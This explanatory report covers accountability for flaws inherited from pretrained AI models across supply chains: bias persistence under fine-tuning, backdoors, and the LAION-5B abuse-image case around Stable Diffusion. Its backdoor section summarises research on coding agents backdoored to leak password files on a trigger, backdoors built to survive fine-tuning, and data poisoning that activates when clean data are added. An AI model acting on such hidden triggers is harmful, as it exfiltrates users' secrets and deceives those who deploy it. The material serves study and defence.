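# Accountability for Flaws Inherited from Pretrained AI Models

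## What is an inherited flaw, and who is in the supply chain?

Many companies build AI products by taking a model that another organisation trained and training it a little further on their own data. An inherited flaw is a defect that the original model learned and that remains in the product. A company can therefore sell a product with a flaw that it did not create, does not know about and perhaps cannot repair. Accountability for inherited flaws concerns who has to look for them, tell others about them, repair them, and pay when they hurt someone.

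The first model in this arrangement is the base model, which is trained on broad data and which others adapt for their own products. A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text from the tokens before it. After every batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions slightly better. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode grammar and many facts. They also encode errors and prejudices from the text, with no labels to distinguish these from the facts.

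Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on a smaller, more specific dataset, starting from the base model's parameters instead of random ones. The fine-tuner gets general ability without paying to create it, but also inherits whatever else the base model learned, including any flaws. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares AI components to the ingredients of a soup, which mix together, unlike Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined or separated. It is hard to tell from the fine-tuned model alone which component a behaviour came from.

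Whether something counts as a flaw depends on the use. A base model that reads one regional dialect badly is no worse for writing software, and its developer might reasonably never have tested it on that dialect. A fault in a fine-tuned product may also come from skew in the fine-tuner's own data rather than from upstream. The obvious test is to look for the same defect in the base model, but the result can mislead if the pretraining and fine-tuning data have the same skew. The defect then has two causes, and removing one may leave it in place.

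### Kinds of inherited flaw

The main kinds are easiest to grasp from invented examples:

- Social bias: the base model learned from text in which surgeons are nearly always men, and a tool that drafts job references describes equally qualified men and women differently.
- Political slant: the base model learned from censored material, and a homework app built on it gives schoolchildren one government's version of a disputed event.
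- Factual gaps: the training text hardly mentions a medicine sold in only one country, and a pharmacy chatbot makes up the dose.
- Memorised private data: a stranger's phone number stood on a web page in the training data, and a customer-service bot reproduces it when a user happens to type the words that preceded it.
- Weak resistance to misuse: the base model refuses to write a scam email but complies if the request is for a scene in a novel, and so does the office assistant made from it.
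- Hidden backdoors: a coding model writes sound code until a particular phrase appears in the request, and then adds a security hole. A backdoor is hidden behaviour of this sort, which appears only when its trigger is present.

Some of these flaws are harder to notice than others. A tester who suspects a factual gap can ask the model about it, but a backdoor does not show up in any test that lacks the trigger. How much these flaws persist after fine-tuning is an empirical question.

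### Open-weight and hosted models

What a company can do about a flaw depends partly on how it gets access to the base model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The company can inspect the weights, train them further and run the model on its own servers, and its copy keeps working whatever the original developer does later. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. Customers send it input over the internet and receive its output, and they can customise it, if at all, only with the host's tools.

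A company that hosts a model keeps a good deal of power over it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes standard-form contracts, at least for smaller customers, in which providers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will. The same power lets a host repair a flaw for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this because it cannot change the copies on other people's machines.

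A typical fine-tuner of an open-weight model has all of its parameters but no full record of the text it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. There are exceptions outside that comparison, including a Swiss public consortium that released its model's data and training code along with the weights.

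### From developer to hospital

In a hypothetical supply chain, a developer trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and releases it as an open-weight model. A software firm fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens to sort patients' messages by urgency, and a hospital uses the finished product. The model underrates symptoms when patients describe them in one dialect, a flaw it had before the software firm fine-tuned it.

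The software firm in this case chose only the fine-tuning data, which amount to one token for every 150,000 in the original training. Fine-tuning could still remove the flaw, because a small amount of well-chosen data can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

Four roles are in play. The base-model developer trains and releases the base model, and the fine-tuner trains it further. The system maker wraps the model in a usable product, with a screen, filters and standing instructions. The deployer uses that product in its work. "Upstream" means nearer to the original training and "downstream" nearer to the final user, so the developer is upstream of everyone else here. One organisation can hold several roles, as the software firm does. (The EU AI Act attaches legal duties to some of these roles under names of its own.)

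| Role | Who holds it in the case | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | The organisation that released the model | Its training data and its own tests, but not the hospital's patients | Future versions, but not copies that others hold |
| Fine-tuner | The software firm | The parameters and its own 100 million tokens, but not the other 15 trillion | The parameters of its own copy |
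| System maker | The software firm again | How the whole product handles a message | Instructions, filters, urgency thresholds, the choice of base model |
| Deployer | The hospital | Patients' messages and what later happened to the patients | How far staff rely on the ranking, and whether to use the product at all |

Real chains are often longer, and a flaw in the product may not come from the model's parameters. Every organisation along the chain can add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation can see only the prompts it wrote. A hospital that notices odd rankings may therefore be unable to tell whether they come from an inherited flaw or from a badly worded sentence that a supplier recently added to its prompt.

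### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an organisation cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but it may know nothing about the links beyond them. Even where it knows its suppliers' names, it may not know how they trained or tested what they supply.

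Hopkins and colleagues formalize the same idea. They draw the chain as a graph in which each model or dataset is a point, with an arrow from each component to anything made from it. If the maker of a component knows its ancestors only up to *m* arrows back, the maker can't see interactions between ancestors further back than that. For example, if two of a model's sources both drew on the same older dataset, the model may be overconfident about whatever that dataset covered, and its maker would have no reason to watch for this.

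They treat control separately from knowledge. They call control "dispersed" when upstream organisations can make a choice whose effects no downstream adjustment can reverse. A downstream firm in that position can reach its own design goals only by changing supplier. So a fine-tuner could know everything about a flaw and still be unable to remove it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a flaw fails to travel down the supply chain. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk arises only when several suppliers' technologies interact, so it appears only in use. The last two reasons fit the patient-message case better than the first, because weak comprehension of a dialect becomes dangerous when someone other than the developer puts the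 model in charge of a queue of patients.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that assessing a risk properly takes knowledge of both how the model was made and how people use it, and that in many cases no single organisation has enough of both. Laws that make one organisation responsible for assessing and managing the risk may therefore require something it cannot do.

This argument is based on the structure of the industry, not on measurement, and mainly concerns hosted services. Open weights extend the horizon for the fine-tuner, who can examine the parameters, which a hosted model's customer cannot. They shorten it for the developer, who lacks even the customer list that a host would have. The horizon makes a flaw's origin much harder to find than the flaw itself. The software firm can discover that its product misreads a dialect without seeing the 15 trillion tokens, as long as it has a reason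 to test messages in that dialect.

### How large the chain is

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to map these relationships. It draws on more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, collected through Google searches on 36 large model providers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted the relationships it found between organisations, such as supply deals and investments. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations. Stricter filtering leaves 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, with a relationship counted once for each month in which it appears.

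Counting only supply relationships, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI. One chain in the data runs from OpenAI through Microsoft to ByteDance, which accesses OpenAI's models under a licence for Microsoft's cloud. Among 1,204 companies with model-related ties, the best-connected tenth account for about 85 percent of the relationships. The search began with the large providers, which must exaggerate their share somewhat, but if the figure is roughly right, a flaw in one popular base model could reach a great many products.

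The links in the map seem fairly reliable. Cen and colleagues checked 50 random links by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources they could not check and one had the wrong status. Omissions are the bigger worry. The searches were in English, from a single location, and could not reach private contracts. If a firm downloads an open-weight model and tells nobody, there is no document to find, and this is probably the most important case for inherited flaws.

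In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation of American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" with no disclosure of its origin.

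IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three companies used Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of them in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so there was no contract to trace. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public learned about the base model only because an independent developer recognised it.

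Lower cost explains much of the appeal of open-weight models. The gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, fell from about 50 percent to minus 50 percent by June 2026 because of what it paid for models, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). The margin turned positive after the company built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

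It is unclear how common this is. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairs' report puts Chinese models at 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. But many of those downloads were presumably experiments rather than parts of products. The chairs also chose their three companies as illustrations, and they are more concerned with dependence on China than with defects in models. They do document well that a widely used American product can contain a base model without its users knowing, which could happen with a model from any country.

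### Four duties

People who argue about such cases tend to ask who is "responsible", and the word covers at least four different duties.

Finding the flaw means running tests that would reveal it, or noticing it in use. This is hard because averages hide the flaw. Suppose the dialect's speakers send 2 percent of the hospital's messages, and the model ranks 70 percent of their messages correctly, compared with 95 percent of everyone else's. Its overall accuracy is then 94.5 percent, half a point lower than it would be without the flaw, so a hospital that checks only the overall figure will see nothing wrong.

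Disclosing the flaw means telling the people who could act on the information, who may be up or down the supply chain. The developer might warn fine-tuners, if it knew who they were. The hospital might report a pattern of missed emergencies to the software firm, which might pass the report on to the developer. The developer's model may be sorting messages in other hospitals too.

Fixing an inherited flaw can mean removing it from the model's parameters or only preventing it from doing harm. The software firm can retrain its copy or switch to another base model. Switching can be slow: DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, although it could replace most of the others almost immediately. The hospital can't retrain or switch the model. It can have a nurse read every message, but it would then lose most of the benefit it bought the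 product for.

Paying for the harm means compensating the patient who waited in the routine queue with chest pain. Unlike the other three, it requires no knowledge of models, so an insurer could do it. The law can therefore place the cost on someone who could neither have found the flaw nor fixed it, though whether it should is a separate question.

The claim that "the base-model developer is responsible" may thus be right about one duty and wrong about another. It is quite plausible that a developer who knows its model is weak with some dialects should say so, but much less plausible that it should have tested the model for a hospital queue it did not know about.

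## Which flaws survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning removes some inherited flaws and leaves others almost intact. In the experiments so far, the outcome depends mostly on whether the new data contradict the flaw and on how much of the network the fine-tuner retrains.

### Why a flaw can stay in place

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) explains the mechanism with a linear classifier, a simple model that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. At each training step, a weight changes in proportion to the prediction error times the value of its feature in that step's example. If the feature is zero in every example, its weight never changes.

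Suppose a much simplified version of the patient-message model has three features, which count words for chest pain, words for fever and words found only in the dialect. Their weights are 2, 1 and −1.5, and the third weight is the flaw. A message with one chest-pain word scores 2 in the standard language, but only 0.5 if it also contains a dialect word. The software firm fine-tunes the model on 10,000 messages in the standard language. The first two weights may change a good deal, but the third will stay at −1.5, however many such messages the firm uses.

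In general, for an example *x* with correct label *y*, the gradient is (σ(*w*·*x*) − *y*)*x*, where *w* is the list of weights and σ turns the score *w*·*x* into a probability. Every update is therefore a multiple of some example, so training leaves *w* unchanged in any direction at right angles to all the examples. Such directions must exist if there are fewer examples than features.

Large networks are nonlinear, and the same parameters affect many behaviors, so training on one subject also changes behavior on others and may weaken a flaw by accident. The linear case shows why a flaw can persist, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

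A flaw that survives because the fine-tuning data don't cover it also tends to go unnoticed in testing. Firms usually test a fine-tuned model on examples they held back from the same dataset. If that dataset contains no dialect, neither does the test set, and the model can get an excellent score even if it still handles dialect badly.

### Bias in image classifiers

The main experiments on bias, from 2020 to 2024, are now out of date. They used image classifiers and language models with perhaps a hundredth of the parameters of a small model today, and none of the fine-tuned models wrote free text. Their designs are still useful because they separate the influence of the base model from that of the fine-tuning data.

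An ordinary model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, associates a chain-link pattern with fences. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, none of them fences, and then laid a chain-link pattern over the test pictures. The model's answers shifted heavily towards one category. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was unaffected, so the fault must have come from the base model.

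They also built a biased base model on purpose. They took 4,000 portraits of old men, 4,000 of young women, and 1,000 each of young men and old women from a set of celebrity portraits, and trained a network to tell old faces from young ones. It learned to use sex as a shortcut for judging age. They then fine-tuned it on women only, half of them old and half young, and it still tended to call men old. This happened whether they retrained the whole network or only its last layer. Adding men to the data, balanced by age, did not remove the bias when they retrained only the last layer.

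The clearest result on repair comes from Salman and colleagues, who studied an artificial bias in a base model that had learned to associate a yellow square with dogs. They added the square equally often to every category of the fine-tuning pictures, so that it no longer predicted the category. Retraining the whole network on these pictures removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it.

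Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They trained one base model to tell men from women, which gave it strongly gendered features. They trained three control models to recognise other attributes, such as hats. For each of 11 further attributes, they fine-tuned all four models on 1,024 portraits and compared how often each model wrongly reported the attribute for women and for men. After fine-tuning, the gendered model was no more biased than the most biased control for seven attributes, but it was more biased than all the controls for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

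Fine-tuned models were more likely to inherit a flaw when the attribute was closely correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few fine-tuning images. The choice of base model stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias by changing the mix of fine-tuning images. In one dataset, women made up 20 percent of the people with eye bags, and a popular base model fine-tuned on it had a gap of 0.46 between the false positive rates for men and women. Raising the women's share to 30 percent cut the gap to 0.27 without reducing accuracy. At 40 percent, the gap was 0.05 and the accuracy score fell from 0.88 to 0.85. The original gap came from both the base model and the skewed fine-tuning data, but the researchers didn't have to separate the two effects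 to reduce it.

Flaws caused by gaps in a base model's training data were even easier to fix. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned two base models, one pretrained on ImageNet and one on more diverse pictures, to recognise household objects. They used 128 photographs, a tenth of which came from a geographically diverse collection. On test pictures from that collection, the ImageNet model's top five guesses included the right object 8.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.1 percent for the other model. Doubling the diverse share of the fine-tuning set, which meant about 13 more diverse photographs, raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7 percent.

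Salman and colleagues found that bias persists, while Wang and Russakovsky found that it is easy to overwrite. Wang and Russakovsky point out that they retrained every layer, whereas Salman and colleagues often froze all but the last. This probably explains only part of the difference, because Salman and colleagues also found inherited bias after retraining the whole network, in cases where the new data had no bearing on the bias because it contained no fences, or no men. The corrections that worked used data that contradicted the bias. A fine-tuner who removes every prejudiced example from its own dataset may therefore not correct the base model.

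### Bias in language models

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) examined whether bias in fine-tuned language models comes from the base model at all. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to flag toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they altered the base model's bias in several ways, then checked whether the finished classifier changed.

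The classifier's bias mostly did not come from the base model. After researchers applied an algorithm that reduces bias in the base model, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". The researchers also fine-tuned a network that had random parameters and no pretraining, and its disparities across occupations were nearly the same as the pretrained model's, with a correlation of 0.93. A random network has no learned bias to pass on, so the biographies used for fine-tuning must have been enough to produce the pattern.

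Steed and colleagues used a regression to compare the effects of bias in the base model and bias in the fine-tuning data. In the occupation task, a 10 percent rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5 percent rise in the ratio of women's recognition rate to men's. A large change in the base model's bias went with only a 0.5 percent change in that ratio. The base model mattered more in the toxicity task, where an increase of one standard deviation in its negative sentiment towards a group went with 3.7 percent more false alarms. A 10 percent rise in toxic mentions of the group in the fine-tuning data went with 6.3 percent more.

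One of their results does show inheritance, and it fits the linear example well. They removed every mention of certain groups from the toxicity data so that the classifier could not learn about those groups from fine-tuning. In a network without pretraining, the old pattern of bias disappeared. In pretrained RoBERTa it remained, and the classifier flagged the word "gay" on its own as toxic. RoBERTa had presumably learned this association from the web, and the fine-tuning data contained nothing to counter it.

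Rebalancing failed too, which is surprising because it had worked for Wang and Russakovsky's portraits. Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but the disparities hardly changed. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the tests with a similar model, BERT, and suggest an explanation. Both teams used biographies with the pronouns already removed, but other words, such as "mother", still revealed the person's sex. Rebalancing did not help in the BERT tests either, but deleting the 75 words that BERT represented as closest to "he" and "she" reduced the pretrained model's bias for every occupation.

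Upstream repairs can still reduce bias after fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech on half of a dataset, using a bias-reducing method, and then fine-tuned it on the other half without the method. On a set of artificial test sentences, a measure of unequal false alarms between groups was 10.0, compared with 17.7 when neither stage used the method. Fine-tuning RoBERTa directly with the method gave 4.8. On real comments from the dataset, the upstream repair lowered the measure only from 37.4 to 34.3, while the direct method lowered it to 18.7. Steed and colleagues may have seen so little effect because they applied a general-purpose correction to the base model's representation of words, whereas Jin and colleagues targeted the bias that mattered in the later task.

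The papers' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. If the fine-tuning data are strongly biased, they largely determine the result, and cleaning the base model achieves little. If the data contain nothing relevant to the flaw, the base model's associations can survive. If the data contradict the flaw, fine-tuning mostly removes it, provided that the fine-tuner retrains the whole network and has found the words or images that carry the bias.

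In the patient-message case, whether the flaw survives depends on the firm's 100 million tokens. It will probably persist if they include few messages in the dialect, and may well disappear if they include many with correct urgency labels. But if the labels come from nurses who also underrated the urgency of these messages, fine-tuning will teach the model the flaw again, and a better base model would not have prevented it.

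### The cost of undoing an upstream choice

A base-model developer's well-intentioned choices can also restrict fine-tuners. Hopkins and colleagues studied what happens when the developer has made a model fair in one respect and the fine-tuner wants something else.

As an illustration, suppose the developer trains a model so that its output hardly depends on a patient's sex. The software firm wants its urgency scores to take sex into account, because some illnesses present differently in women, but it does not want them to depend on dialect. In the mathematical setting, the base model turns an input into a list of features, and its output is a weighted sum of them. The fine-tuner keeps the features and chooses a new list of weights, *r*. Three quantities matter:

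- ε_p is the most that the base model's average output changes with the attribute the developer cared about (here sex).
- ε_v is the same quantity for the fine-tuned model.
- η_v is the most that the fine-tuned model's average output changes with the attribute the fine-tuner cares about (here dialect).

The theorem states that, under certain conditions,

(ε_v / ε_p) · A ≤ ‖*r*‖ ≤ η_v · B,

where ‖*r*‖ is the overall size of the new weights, and A and B depend on the models and the kinds of fairness involved. On the left, a fine-tuner who wants to restore a dependence that the developer almost eliminated needs large weights. On the right, large weights are possible only if the output also depends noticeably on dialect.

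Suppose A = 1, B = 50, and the firm wants ε_v = 0.05. If the developer left ε_p at 0.05, the size of the weights must be at least 1, so η_v must be at least 0.02. If the developer reduced ε_p to 0.01, the size of the weights must be at least 5, so η_v must be at least 0.1. The firm can undo the developer's choice, but it must then accept five times as much dependence on dialect or give up some accuracy.

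Hopkins and colleagues tested the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The task is to identify the kind of bird, and the background serves as the sensitive attribute. They trained base models with penalties for unfairness that ranged from zero to very strong, using three definitions of fairness: equal rates of positive classification, equal rates of false positives, and equal rates of both false and true positives. They then fine-tuned the last layer of each model with penalties over the same range. In all, they trained more than 10,000 models.

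The stronger the developer's upstream penalty, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness that fine-tuning could reach. The developer's definition of fairness affected these combinations more than the fine-tuner's did. Using the same definition at both stages did not consistently eliminate this decline.

This is a milder problem than dispersed control, because the fine-tuner can still reverse the choice, though doing so has drawbacks. The evidence is narrow. The theorem gives no general size for A and B, the experiment used one set of bird pictures, and in both, the fine-tuner changes only the last layer. The earlier image studies suggest that retraining every layer would give the fine-tuner more freedom. The result is not an argument against making base models fair, as Hopkins and colleagues stress, because ignoring fairness is also a choice with downstream effects.

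### Backdoors

In practice, ordinary fine-tuning weakens backdoors considerably, even though its data almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. If large networks behaved like the linear classifier, fine-tuning would leave backdoors unchanged.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning in coding agents, in which a language model edits and runs software by itself. They used three models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, each with a backdoor that made it leak a file of passwords and keys when the trigger was present. Before fine-tuning, the backdoor worked every time. After 3,000 updates on harmless programming tasks, it worked in 8, 20 and 7 of 100 triggered tests respectively. After subsequent reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for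 success, the figures were 7, 20 and 8.

These rates are low for an ordinary fault but not for a deliberate attack. If an attacker could present the trigger 20 times, with an independent 7 percent chance of success each time, the backdoor would have about a 77 percent chance of working at least once. Zhan and colleagues could measure the decline from 100 percent only because they knew the trigger. In 100 matching tests without it, the reinforcement-trained models never leaked anything.

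Attackers can also design backdoors to survive fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues built such a version of the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model, and it still worked in 74 of 100 tests after fine-tuning and 76 after reinforcement learning. The final agent solved as many ordinary programming problems as the one with the weaker backdoor, so its normal performance did not reveal the backdoor.

A fine-tuner who suspects a backdoor can try a more deliberate defence. It trains in a second backdoor, whose trigger it knows, and then trains that one out again, in the hope that the unknown one goes with it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments of this kind on one model with 8 billion parameters. After the first step, they sorted the original backdoors into four outcomes:

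- Erasure, in about 56 percent of experiments: the trigger produced the original harmful action in at most 5 percent of tests.
- Rerouting, in 19 percent: the old trigger now set off the action of the new backdoor.
- Persistence, in 15 percent: the original action still occurred in more than 15 percent of triggered tests.
- Partial survival, in 10 percent: the original action occurred in between 5 and 15 percent of tests.

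Training out the known backdoor then removed almost all of the surviving backdoors. These figures measure the effect of a special defence, so they do not show how often ordinary fine-tuning erases a backdoor. Judged by the same thresholds, though, Zhan and colleagues' weaker backdoor partially survived ordinary fine-tuning in two of their models and persisted in the third.

The defence worked better when the two triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names. The original action then never persisted, although rerouting could still occur. A fine-tuner who does not know the trigger can only guess its type. Several backdoors in one model were harder to remove than one. With two to four present, the first step erased only about 36 percent of them. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in a treated model's intermediate layers, even though the harmful action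 had stopped. It is unclear whether later training could revive the action.

Adding clean data is not always a safeguard either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer users with a certain name in German. These examples had no effect on their own, but when the researchers added 100,000 similar clean examples, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time for that name and never for other names. More training on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

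The proposed explanation is that when every example contains the trigger, nothing in the training data ties the hidden behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task in general. Clean examples, which present the same task without the trigger, provide that contrast. The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though it was smaller. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent under an instruction that served as the trigger, but did not change under an ordinary instruction.

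Clarke and colleagues studied flaws in fine-tuning data, not flaws inherited from a base model. But one company's fine-tuned model may become another company's base model. A firm that checks a purchased dataset by training only on that dataset could also wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The danger is fairly specific, since unrelated clean data did not produce the effect and tended to weaken it.

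### Persistence by type of flaw

Fine-tuned models also inherit weak resistance to misuse. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that they share more weaknesses with their own base model than with unrelated ones. Evidence on the other types of flaw is uneven, and these experiments provide none for two of them.

| Type of flaw | Does it survive fine-tuning? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
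| Social bias that the new data do not touch | Often, though less when the whole network is open to retraining | Salman and colleagues on images; the toxicity task of Steed and colleagues |
| Social bias that the new data contradict | Mostly not, if the fine-tuner retrains every layer | Wang and Russakovsky and Salman and colleagues, on images |
| Social bias that the new data share | Yes, but mainly because fine-tuning teaches it again | Steed and colleagues; Baksi and colleagues |
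| Gaps in what the model has seen | Yes, but a few relevant examples can help a great deal | Wang and Russakovsky, on images; no test of missing facts in language models |
| Limits from an upstream fairness choice | Reversible, at a cost in accuracy or in the fine-tuner's own fairness goal | Hopkins and colleagues: a theorem and one image dataset, last layer only |
| Backdoor, after ordinary fine-tuning | Weakened but still present, and much stronger if the attacker planned for fine-tuning | Zhan and colleagues, on three coding models |
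| Backdoor, after defensive fine-tuning | Erased in about 56 percent of cases at the first step, and in almost all after the second | Huang and colleagues, on one model |
| Weak resistance to misuse | Yes, at least in part | Tan and colleagues, on several families of language models |
| Political slant; memorised private data | Unknown | No test in any of these experiments |

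## What inherited flaws have been found in real models and products?

Flaws found in products are harder to trace to their source than flaws in laboratory studies, which researchers usually introduced themselves. Investigators often don't have the training data or even the name of the base model, and they have traced flaws thoroughly in very few cases. The best documented case began with photographs of child abuse in a public dataset.

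### Abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data

Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight image generators that first appeared in 2022. Some versions can produce sexual images of children, and so can many of the models and apps that other people have built on them.

The developers trained these models on parts of LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. The non-profit LAION compiled the list from a public archive of web pages, with funding from Stability AI, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion. Some of the links led to photographs of real abuse.

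Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, tried to measure how much child sexual abuse material (CSAM) the LAION dataset contained. Most American researchers cannot legally view such images, so he worked with digital fingerprints computed from them. He sent links that LAION's own software had marked as unsafe to PhotoDNA, a tool that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2023). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view the images, checked the matches. Thiel also searched the dataset for pictures similar to the confirmed ones. He found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008.

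It is less certain how much these photographs contributed to what the models can do. A model can combine what it has learned about children and about adult pornography without being trained on any images of abuse. Thiel thinks the abuse images probably have some influence beyond that, and worries most about repeated images of the same victim. But *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) treats the case as a plain example of inheritance.

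Hundreds of the abuse images were in the English part of LAION's list, but nobody seems to have established how many of them Stable Diffusion v1-5 was trained on. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, training began with 237,000 steps on the English part, at 2,048 images per step. That makes about 485 million images, so this stage can't have covered more than about a quarter of the roughly two billion images in the English part. Later stages used smaller selections, such as pictures with a high score for visual appeal.

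Several people had reason to suspect a problem before Thiel's report. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove illegal images but there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone flagged a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models and datasets. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and they had removed it anyway. Google's developers had audited an earlier LAION dataset, found pornography and racist slurs in it, and judged it unfit for public use. Google never released the model it trained on that dataset.

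Fine-tuners received much vaguer information. The model card for Stable Diffusion 1.5 warns that LAION-5B contains "adult material" and that the model is unfit for products without extra safeguards, but it does not mention abuse.

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from the press, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

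If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 links that matched suspected abuse material, anyone could have found them by comparing the old list with the new one. LAION therefore also deleted about 65 million other links that its filters had flagged as suspicious.

LAION thinks that more than half of the 2,236 links were already dead. LAION calls this number an upper bound, but it covers only material that somebody had already identified. Lists from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada accounted for at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089, nearly half of the entries LAION removed, must have come from Thiel's list alone. Thiel considers his own count a significant underestimate, and this seems the safer view.

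None of this changed the models that developers had already trained on the old list. The most popular was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people downloaded from Hugging Face more than six million times in one month of 2024, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). It was fine-tuned from an earlier model, Stable Diffusion 1.2.

It was not obvious whether Runway or Stability AI should answer for version 1.5. Runway released it, but Stability AI had paid for the computing power. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that Stability AI at first asked Hugging Face to take the model down as leaked intellectual property, then withdrew the request. After Thiel's report, Stability AI pointed out that Runway had released the model.

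Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, more than eight months after the report. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, a researcher had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained.

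By then there were many copies of the model. Eight months after the story had been in the news, IEEE Spectrum found the model and hundreds of derivatives on Civitai, another model-sharing site. A Civitai spokesperson said the company had no knowledge of the training data. Hugging Face disabled a copy of the original dataset and directed users to the cleaned one, but it has also hosted an archive copy of the model, which its page describes as identical to the file Runway took down.

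Stability AI had tried to fix the problem at its source before Thiel's report. In November 2022 it said it had filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Some users complained of censorship. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes research that found this version was much less popular than those before and after it, and that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. If a developer fixes a flaw by removing something many users want, those users may stay with the old model.

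Some of the blame also lies with people who modify pretrained models. Offenders have fine-tuned image generators on real abuse photographs to depict particular victims. The resulting model's harmful ability is partly inherited from the original model and partly added by the fine-tuning.

Three teenagers in Tennessee say that someone used an app to turn their photographs into sexual images. In July 2026 they added Stability AI to a class action, alleging that the app relied on its models. Stability AI replied that it has "implemented robust safeguards". CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that the teenagers' complaint also alleges that the company knew about the abuse images when it released the first version. That release came more than a year before Thiel's report, so the plaintiffs will need other evidence of what the company knew.

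Even if they are right about the app, the photographs in LAION-5B may not have made the images possible, because the model's general ability to depict naked bodies might have been enough. None of these accounts mentions a penalty for LAION, Runway or Stability AI.

### Chinese political positions in Japanese models

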